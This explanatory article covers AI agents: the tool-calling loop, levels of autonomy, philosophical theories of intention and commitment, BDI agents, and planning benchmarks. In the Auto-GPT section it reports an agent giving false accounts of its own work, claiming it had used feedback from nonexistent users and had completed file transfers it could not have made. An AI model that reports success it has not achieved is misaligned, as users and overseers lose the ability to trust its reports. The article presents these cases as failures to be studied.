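# Autonomy in AI agents, from writing plans to pursuing goals over long periods

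## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean for one to work autonomously?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends. Agents repair software, operate web browsers, compile research reports and order stock from suppliers. The word had many competing meanings until recently. The programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions from his readers. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a single sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

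A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness or scaffold, turns it into a system that acts. The harness gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the harness carries it out. To delete a file, for example, the model writes a line of text naming the command, and the harness runs it.

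### The loop, step by step

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a typical case. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, definitions of the tools (one runs commands on the computer, another updates a written plan), rules about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. One pass through this loop is called a step, and a complete attempt at a task is called a run.

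Suppose a programmer reports that one test in a calendar program fails and asks the agent to fix it. The run might go like this:

1. The model requests a run of the tests. The harness runs them and appends the report: the program rejects 29 February 2024.
2. The model requests the file with the calendar rules. The harness appends its contents, in which February always has 28 days.
3. The model outputs an edit that gives February 29 days in every year divisible by four. The harness changes the file and appends a confirmation.
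4. The model requests the tests again. The 2024 test passes, but a test for 1900 now fails, because 1900 was not a leap year.
5. The model outputs a second edit, with an exception for century years that 400 does not divide.
6. The model requests the tests once more, and all of them pass.

The model then reports the repair in a message with no tool call, which ends the loop. A model that had to answer in one go might well have delivered the faulty rule from step 3, but here the test at step 4 revealed the mistake. Only a message without a tool call stops the basic loop, so the harness would also have returned control to the user if the model had reported success after step 3.

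The model carries nothing over from one step to the next except the text that the harness sends it, and Codex sends the entire history every time. If each step adds *k* tokens, a run of *n* steps sends roughly *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. A run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens ends with a prompt of 100,000 tokens and sends about five million in total. Providers reduce the computation needed by reusing earlier results for the unchanged beginning of the prompt. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, is a harder limit. When a run approaches it, Codex replaces the earlier history with something shorter, a process called compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a summary and continued from that, losing any details the summary left out.

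### Where the pattern came from

The usual reference for this design is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting". Earlier systems had parts of the design. OpenAI's WebGPT browsed the web to answer questions, and Google's SayCan used a language model to propose actions for a robot. Inner Monologue, another robotics project, fed observations of the robot's surroundings back to the model. In a separate line of research, models wrote out their reasoning before answering but could not check facts along the way. *ReAct* combined this written reasoning with the ability to act.

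In Yao and colleagues' formal description, an agent at time *t* chooses its next action based on its context *cₜ* = (*o₁*, *a₁*, …, *oₜ*), the sequence of its observations and actions so far. They enlarged the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all pieces of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context and so can influence what the model does later. On this account, writing a plan is an action that affects only the text the model will read next.

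They tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player must find and use objects in a simulated house, sometimes over more than 50 moves. The model, Google's PaLM, had no special training for the game and saw only a couple of worked examples in its prompt. With the best of six prompts, it completed 71% of 134 unseen games, compared with 45% for the best prompt that contained actions but no thoughts. Another system, trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, completed 37%. On a simulated shopping site the gap was smaller. The model succeeded 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without them, while human experts succeeded about 60% of the time.

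Yao and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers to questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without looking anything up, and for none when it used ReAct. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of the failures with ReAct, up from 16% without it. The model often failed in a way characteristic of ReAct, by getting stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

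Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts caused the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the ALFWorld performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and found that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could lower it. This is a serious objection to treating the 71% as evidence of planning. It matters less for the loop, which has stayed in use longer than the prompting recipe. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, described most current agents, from coding tools to personal assistants, as variations on the same loop.

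### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

The public first learned of the idea in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, a developer with a background in video games, published Auto-GPT, a free program that called GPT-4 repeatedly to work towards goals the user typed in. At about the same time Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, was trying to build a company that GPT-4 would run by itself. His attempt produced BabyAGI, which a friend named after "artificial general intelligence".

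KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) describes three main functions in BabyAGI's code: one executed the first task on a list, one created new tasks based on the result, and one prioritized the list. According to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023), executing a task in Nakajima's original version meant only that GPT-4 wrote a text about doing it. GPT-4 then derived further tasks from that text. Other developers soon added versions that could act on the internet.

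Avram Piltch tested both programs for Tom's Hardware that April. He asked BabyAGI for five tutorials on Windows 11. It listed five, wrote the first, then rewrote the list and started again at number one, sometimes on a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept doing this until he stopped it. Auto-GPT finished a three-page website for an invented company after 45 minutes and dozens of steps. Piltch had specified that the company collected no user data, but the privacy policy Auto-GPT wrote stated that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour.

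In stranger failures, Auto-GPT reported work it had not done. It proposed testing a tutorial on a group of users, and about ten seconds after Piltch gave permission, it reported that it had refined the text based on their feedback, though there were no users. It also referred to its "successes" in transferring files to a web server for which it had no login. In the calendar example, the test results came from outside the model, but here the model received no outside results and instead generated a plausible continuation of the story.

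Most people had given up on both programs by the end of 2023. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), blamed the way developers trained models at the time. GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitating human documents, which contain few examples of how to recover from a language model's mistakes. A small error therefore put it in a situation unlike those in its training data, where another error was more likely. This explanation is reasonable, but it is Lee's own interpretation, and he did not test it on either program.

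In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as that year's major addition to training. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Better models had made a difference even before 2025. The company behind Bolt.new, which builds a working app from a single request, tried to make such a product in early 2024 but found the models' code too inaccurate. It tested the next generation of models in the middle of that year and went ahead with the product.

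That episode points to the model as the limiting factor. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes from more recent research that the harness often limits an agent, since the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better one. Both conclusions can be true, because they describe different periods. The survey's list of unsolved measurement problems includes how much of an agent's ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

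### Three meanings of "long"

Chen and colleagues also separated three properties that people routinely conflate when discussing agents. A *long-horizon* task requires many decisions or actions in sequence. A *long-context* model can take in a great many tokens at once. A system as a whole has *long-term memory* if information available at one step or session is still available at a later one, whether in the context, an external store or the model's parameters.

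A large context window, long-term memory and the ability to work on long tasks can each occur without the others, so a larger context window doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish a longer task. A harness can keep a long task going with a small context window by summarising earlier work, though the summaries may leave out something important. A model with an enormous window has no long-term memory if it keeps nothing between sessions. An assistant may remember a customer's preferences for years but never handle a request of more than two steps.

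A task can take a long time but involve relatively few decisions. Prakash followed an agent that replenishes a manufacturer's stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, then waits three weeks for the goods. The whole task takes nearly a month. The common "time horizon" measure instead uses the time a human expert would need for the task. By that measure, the length of tasks agents can complete has been growing roughly exponentially.

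### How much the human decides

Autonomy is how much a system does without human decisions. It is easy to confuse with capability, and some scales combine the two on purpose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argued for treating them separately. An agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is, while even a simple agent has a great deal if it runs unattended in the background. They held that the developer chooses the level, and defined five, each named for the role the user still has. They illustrated all five with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

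| Level | User's role | What happens to the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises documents | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | Take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks which literature to pursue | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
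| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses sources, data and format, and stops only for logins or sign-off | Approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the log or switch the agent off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale and places it in a tradition that began with a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent that constantly consults a supervising agent would be rated at a low level of autonomy even if no person decided anything. When the concern is human oversight, only human decisions should count.

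Feng and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in Level 4, which is that people who approve many requests may stop reading them. Auto-GPT asked permission before every step by default, but it made approving steps unread easy, because a user could type a short command to approve the next hundred in advance.

BabyAGI shows that an agent can be highly autonomous without being highly capable. It asked for no permission, and Piltch could only watch it or shut it down, which puts it at level 5. It would rank lower on other scales. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves its top level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, and the survey finds no fully autonomous agent in operation. These ratings are compatible because level 5 is based on what a developer permits, while the other scale's top level is based on what a system can do.

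Feng and colleagues also need both ideas. To measure autonomy, they proposed giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding human involvement round by round until its success rate reaches a fixed threshold. The less involvement the agent needs, the higher its score. BabyAGI would do badly on this test, even though its design gave it a lot of freedom. The test measures how much autonomy an agent can sustain, which depends on whether it can make a workable plan, execute it, and stay on course as the steps accumulate. A high score would not show whether the goal is in any sense the agent's own or only a sentence that someone typed into its prompt.

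## What separates having a plan from pursuing a goal?

The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out in 1983 that the word "plan" has two meanings. It can refer to a set of instructions, such as a recipe for bread, or to what a person has in mind after deciding to bake a loaf this afternoon. AI researchers who wrote planning programs at the time used the first meaning. For them, a plan was a data structure, a collection of actions that would produce a certain result under certain conditions.

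That sense was of little use to the computer scientist Martha Pollack, whose program answered questions about electronic mail and had to infer what its users were trying to do. Her paper *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986) defined having a plan as a combination of beliefs and intentions. Someone who has a plan believes that they can perform each act in it, that the acts together will bring about the result, and that each act contributes to it. They also intend to perform each act, to do so as a way of getting the result, and for each act to contribute to it.

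Suppose Pollack plans to find out how her friend Kathy is feeling by phoning the hospital, but Kathy has already gone home. Pollack still has a plan, even though its steps won't work. Correct instructions in a manual, however, don't become anyone's plan until someone intends to follow them. A well-written plan is therefore weak evidence that its author is pursuing the goal.

### What changes when someone adopts a plan

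In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman developed the idea of an adopted plan into a theory of intention, treating intentions as parts of larger plans that are usually incomplete. His summary of the theory, *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), uses the example of a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

The intention controls what the traveller does. If he has decided to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. Because he intends to fly on Sunday, he also has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He doesn't consider an afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. He weighs speed against cost only for the options that fit his existing plans, a later cab or a bus. Finally, he treats the decision to fly as settled.

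Bratman gave two reasons why people form intentions about the future. Deliberation takes time, and people may have little of it when they need to act. People also need to coordinate with themselves and with others. For example, a traveller's wife can meet him at the airport only if he takes the flight he planned to take.

The resistance to reconsidering is the most disputed part of the theory. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement based on what one knows now, with no general reason to act on it if that view turns out to be wrong. Bratman replied that reconsidering takes time and effort and can be disruptive, so it is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs these drawbacks. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Thinking again might waste effort by only confirming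 the choice, or it might reverse the choice but gain too little to justify the time and disruption.

People can't tell which of these cases they are in without doing much of the thinking they hoped to avoid. Bratman answered that people mostly rely on habits, and that a habit about when to reconsider is reasonable if it serves them well enough over the long run. Someone can therefore reasonably carry out a plan that they would have abandoned had they stopped to think. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, objected that this account puts too much emphasis on persistence. In unstable surroundings people often drop intentions without reconsidering them, and Makowski proposed flexibility, which he called plasticity, as a further requirement on plans.

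### Rules for giving up a goal

Anyone who wants to build such an agent has to specify when it may let go. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined commitment in formal logic by stating the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. In the strictest version, which *Modeling Rational Agents* describes as fanatical commitment, the agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. Write B for "the agent believes" and □¬*p* for "*p* will never be true". The agent may then drop the goal *p* only if

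B*p* ∨ B□¬*p*.

A weaker version also ties the goal to a reason, and releases the agent if it stops believing that the reason holds.

Both conditions concern what the agent believes, so an agent with false beliefs can satisfy the rule and still fail to achieve its goal. For example, Auto-GPT has reported file transfers that never took place. The rule would allow an agent that believed such a report to stop.

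Researchers used these ideas to build a family of programs called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains why all three parts are needed, using the example of an aircraft-sequencing system then on trial at Sydney airport. Beliefs record the state of the world, including the wind, and desires record the objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01. A program with only these two parts would have to recalculate its best action whenever anything changed, and the wind might change again during the calculation. An ordinary program has the opposite fault, since it runs to completion even if its instructions no longer make sense. Rao and Georgeff therefore stored the chosen course of action as a third part, the intentions, which the system reconsiders only when something significant happens.

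They also distinguished three degrees of commitment. Suppose a strong headwind makes the 19:00 landing impossible. A *blindly committed* agent refuses any change of belief that conflicts with its commitment, so it would keep issuing instructions for 19:00. A *single-minded* agent would accept the new information and drop the target. An *open-minded* agent would too, but if its objectives changed, it would also drop a landing time that was still possible.

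Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), set out the basic loop of a BDI agent:

1. Observe the world and update the beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the current intentions.
3. If so, list the options, choose among them, and make a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. Carry out the next action in the plan, then return to the beginning.

The second line determines how committed the agent is. An agent that always answers yes there never settles on anything, while one that always answers no is an ordinary program.

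### The Tileworld experiments

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which an agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. They compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Commitment was effective, but how well each policy performed depended on how fast the world changed.

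Pollack repeated the work in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a more complicated Tileworld where agents also had to manage fuel and earned more for putting tiles in holes of the same shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent outscored the least committed at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

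The committed agent's advantage was greatest at intermediate speeds. In a slow world there is time to think about every new option, so the committed agent gains little by ignoring some of them. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking hurts performance more, but so does passing up a good opportunity. At the fastest setting both agents did badly.

Schut and Wooldridge also varied how long planning took. They ran 25 trials per setting, each lasting 15,000 time steps on a grid 20 squares wide. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it planned again after every move and so spent about four time steps planning for each one it spent moving.

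Schut and Wooldridge saw the cautious policy win when planning took no time, but Pollack never saw it win. The difference in planning time is the most likely explanation, since Pollack attributed the value of commitment to the reasoning it saves. However, the two Tileworlds also differed in other ways, and neither experiment isolated the effect of planning time.

Schut and Wooldridge's main interest was a third agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. It did so whenever

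distance to its current hole > average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes.

If the average distance is 10 squares and about four holes have appeared since the agent last deliberated, the threshold is 2.5. The agent would reconsider its plan if it were five squares from its target, but would carry on if it were two squares away. When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both fixed policies at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it scored about as well as the bold agent with far fewer moves. It also became less committed to its plans as planning time increased, because more could change while it planned.

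The designers helped this agent by giving it statistics on how often holes appear. Cariani (2024), in *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents*, complained that the detailed rules proposed so far are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. The Tileworld rule is certainly specific to its task. Still, the experiments establish that no fixed level of commitment is best everywhere, so persistence alone is a poor measure of how well an agent pursues a goal.

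### What pursuit requires beyond a plan

Five requirements follow from this work. A document containing a plan meets none of them, however good the plan is.

| Requirement | What the agent does | Typical sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Acts when the time comes | A finished plan and no action |
| Monitoring | Compares results with what it expected | Claims of success that no result supports |
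| Replanning | Looks for another means when one fails, and keeps the goal | Repeating the failed action, or giving up at once |
| Resisting distraction | Passes over options that conflict with the plan, unless they are important enough | Starting over, or following each new suggestion |
| Stopping | Lets go when the goal is achieved or impossible | Working on after success, or quitting early |

Starting comes from Bratman's point that intentions control conduct, and stopping from Cohen and Levesque's rule. Monitoring and replanning appear together in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), whose list of the roles of intention includes tracking success and tending to try again after failure. Resistance to distraction allows an exception because Pollack's agents ignored options that conflicted with their plans unless an option was important enough to trigger an override.

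The agent that repaired the calendar program met four of the requirements: it acted, checked its edits, replaced the faulty edit and stopped when the tests passed. Its run doesn't show whether it could resist distraction, because nothing competed with the repair. BabyAGI, which kept restarting its task list, failed the distraction requirement and is an extreme case of a cautious agent.

A researcher can check these requirements by interfering with a run, for example by blocking the planned route halfway through. An agent that is only following instructions will continue with steps that no longer work, while one pursuing the goal will look for another route.

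### What could play these roles in a language-model agent

A BDI agent stores its intentions separately from its beliefs and keeps them until its program reaches an instruction to reconsider them. The basic loop of a language-model agent has no separate store for intentions and no such instruction, so the agent can change course at every step. In that respect it resembles a cautious agent, but it can behave quite differently, as the ReAct agents that got stuck repeating themselves did. The agent's degree of commitment depends on the model's training and the text in its context, and no programmer has set it explicitly.

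The most obvious candidate for the intention is the **goal text**, the user's request in the prompt. It states the goal and can influence every action. But any web page the agent opens enters the same context, and if the page contains instructions, only the model's training and any markings in the prompt distinguish them from the user's. Compaction can also shorten or remove the request unless the harness protects it.

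A **to-do file** looks more like one of Bratman's partial plans. The model can begin with a rough outline, add detail later and mark items as done. The file can also help the model monitor its progress and return to the task after an interruption. The resemblance is loose because the file is a plan only in the sense of a data structure. It has no effect unless the model reads it, and the model can tick off an item without having done the work.

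The **harness** provides much of the persistence. It keeps calling the model for another step, and it can restart an agent that has been waiting three weeks for a delivery. During those weeks the model isn't running, and the commitment consists of a stored record and a timer, much as a traveller's intention to fly on Sunday survives a night's sleep. But the harness can keep the loop running even when the model is no longer working toward the goal. The basic loop can also end before the goal is reached, because any message without a tool call stops it. A developer can make this stricter by adding a verifier, a separate check such as a set of tests, and not letting the run end until the work passes. If the goal is impossible and the harness has no other way to stop, the result is blind commitment, in which the agent keeps trying indefinitely.

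The last candidate is **trained habit**, which closely parallels Bratman's account. He held that people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider their plans, and that their habits are reasonable if they lead to good results over time. Reinforcement learning likewise favours habits that lead to good results, which can include retrying after an error or abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits suit the tasks the model was trained on. A model that learned to persist on coding problems, where little changes unless the agent changes it, may persist too long in a market where prices change from minute to minute. The Tileworld results give a reason to expect this, though they come from much simpler agents.

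These parts could together meet all five requirements even if the model alone met none, so the checklist applies to the whole agent. The checklist doesn't determine whether the goals belong to the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep division between theories that treat intention as a mental state that explains action and theories that do not. An engineer doesn't need to choose between these theories to test whether an agent replans after a failure.

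## Can language models make sound plans and carry them out?

Planning is the easiest part of an agent's work to test, because a program can check whether a list of moves obeys the rules and reaches the goal. An agent with a sound plan can still fail in execution, by making mistakes while following the plan, or in choice, by correctly working out the best next action and then taking a different one. Researchers have designed experiments to isolate each of these weaknesses, and newer models have already surpassed some of the best-known results.

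### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle that researchers had long used for conventional planning programs. A hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table. It can hold one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. The model reads these rules, a starting arrangement and a goal, then writes a list of moves.

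In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest solution has four moves: lift the yellow block off the orange one, put it down, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the red one. GPT-4's plan had six moves because it also took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table. The plan still counted as correct, since it was legal and reached the goal.

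The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them. It scored 48.1% on a replanning test, in which the researchers stopped a plan partway, put the block being held somewhere unexpected and asked for a new plan. Describing the result of a list of legal moves from a given starting arrangement looks easier, but GPT-4 did this correctly only 31.8% of the time. Looking ahead requires predicting what each move will do, so this score raised doubts about how GPT-4 had found its correct plans.

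The models might have been reproducing similar solutions from their training data. To test this, the researchers made a disguised version in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions and objects. The logic stays the same, so both versions are equally hard for a conventional planning program, which ignores what the names mean.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared ten language models on planning problems. The best model solved 62.6% of the problems when they were written in ordinary terms, but none solved even 5% when the terms were disguised. Including a translation key in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on the disguised problems to only 10%.

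The same paper reported the first big improvement, which came from OpenAI's newly released o1-preview. This is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It also solved 37.3% of problems with a new disguise made of random strings, which was added in case the old one had leaked into the training data. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar pattern in Logistics, a puzzle about moving packages by truck and plane, where o1-preview solved 94% of ordinary problems and 52% of disguised ones.

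The new model's score fell to 23.6% on 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which needed at least 20 moves. When the researchers gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible but wrote out a full plan for 54, which is a bad sign for an agent that should stop when it can't reach its goal. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, whereas a free conventional planner solved all 600 problems in the main set in about a quarter of a second each.

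### Kambhampati's case for an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, who led much of this work, concluded from the early results that language models produce plans by "approximate retrieval", assembling text that resembles plans in their training data. He, Valmeekam and colleagues made this case in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Part of their argument was that a model can't be doing principled reasoning, because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is.

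They also thought that people mistake knowledge about planning for the ability to plan. A model asked for a wedding plan will list sensible things to do. The difficult part is making sure the steps don't interfere with one another, and someone who never carries out the plan won't notice if they do.

Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, has the model propose plans and a separate program check them. If the checker finds an illegal move or an unmet goal, it reports the problem to the model, which proposes another plan. This repeats until a plan passes every check. An accepted plan is as reliable as the checks, but the model may never propose a good one. In earlier tests that Valmeekam and colleagues cited, this arrangement reached 82% on part of the Blocksworld set at a time when models alone did much worse.

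The model can't simply check its own work. Kambhampati's group asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched, and then to criticise its answers. Self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognise its own correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still counted the unreliability of self-correction without outside feedback among the field's most important negative findings.

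The argument from fixed computation has held up less well. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the objection that a model can use more computation by writing out its reasoning, but replied that this changes the nature of the original prompt. Models such as o1 now routinely write out their reasoning, and in September 2024 Kambhampati and two co-authors described o1 as an "approximate reasoner".

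### How well models plan now

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later added models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 moves. The language models had no tools, so they couldn't run a planning program, and separate software checked every plan they wrote. The conventional planners had up to 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems each system solved.

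| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Language models can now plan, at least for problems with complete and explicit rules. Disguising the problems had reduced earlier models' scores almost to zero, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised.

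Gemini could still have benefited from remembering the original puzzles. In four of the eight domains, its written reasoning often identified the puzzle from its structure, for example recognising the box-pushing game Sokoban even though every name had changed. But its total score fell by seven in those domains, and in the other four it also fell by seven, from 141 to 134, so recognising a puzzle doesn't seem to have limited the drop.

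Performance varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain with repetitive sequences of actions, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps in a domain about lifts.

Kambhampati's practical advice is better supported than his claim about ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro found no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and a user can't reliably tell a faulty plan from a sound one without checking it. Corrêa and colleagues used an outside checker to mark the answers. Conventional planners also need far less computing power and are still clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan.

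These tests also leave out much of what makes planning hard for a working agent. Every problem came with a full description of the world, and the effect of every action was certain. An agent ordering stock, for example, doesn't know which suppliers will deliver late.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 40, "grape" is −15 and "chair" is 7, the correct answers are 40, 25 and 32. The model is given both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so any mistake is a mistake of execution.

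The first models tested were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma3 family, and they had to answer at once without written reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

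The researchers tested the parts of the task separately to find out which was difficult. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers but had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The hard part is keeping track of a changing quantity while doing something else. A working agent has to do this all the time, for example when it keeps track of which files it has already changed.

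### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Even a small, constant chance of error makes a long task risky, but Sinha and colleagues found that the chance rose as the task went on. They considered two possible explanations, that the growing context made the model less accurate and that its own earlier mistakes made further ones more likely.

They separated the two by rewriting the model's past answers. In some runs every earlier answer was correct, while in others they planted wrong answers at a chosen rate. They measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model could score perfectly after a history full of errors.

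Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even with an error-free history, which shows that length matters. It fell further as the share of planted errors increased, an effect the researchers named self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse as the planted errors increased.

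This probably happens because a language model learns to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer fits. Timothy B. Lee gave a similar explanation for the failures of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, but it lacked the kind of test that the planted errors provide, though on a much simpler task.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offered two possible explanations, but the experiment doesn't show which is right. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The second is that the software removes the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so the model starts each turn without it, and the new reasoning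 rarely referred to previous answers.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. Instructing models to recheck their earlier totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well because this task requires only the latest total, but on most real tasks the same approach would remove information the agent needs.

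Reasoning also made a large difference to how much a model could do at once. The researchers gave each model many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With it, the results were:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
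| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

All of these models date from 2025, so the figures show only how much models differed then. They also come from only 20 to 50 trials per model. A more basic objection is that numbers can be added in any order, so a model might in principle learn to add up a whole list without following the steps. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with chains of matrix multiplications, where order matters. Models again failed almost immediately without written reasoning and did far better with it.

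In practice, an agent could avoid this difficulty by writing a short program to add the numbers. Sinha and colleagues accepted that tools can do much of this work, but pointed out that many steps are too vague to write as code, and that calling the right tools in the right order also requires reliable execution.

### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

A few months earlier, Apple researchers had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from failures on long puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight.

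Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The models' accuracy dropped sharply at around eight disks and fell to zero with more. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The researchers then put the complete solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The result was the same with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two sets of checkers swap places.

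In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, involves getting pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple counted those cases as failures.

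Lawsen also objected that long solutions might not fit in the models' output. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones, although the number of trials was small.

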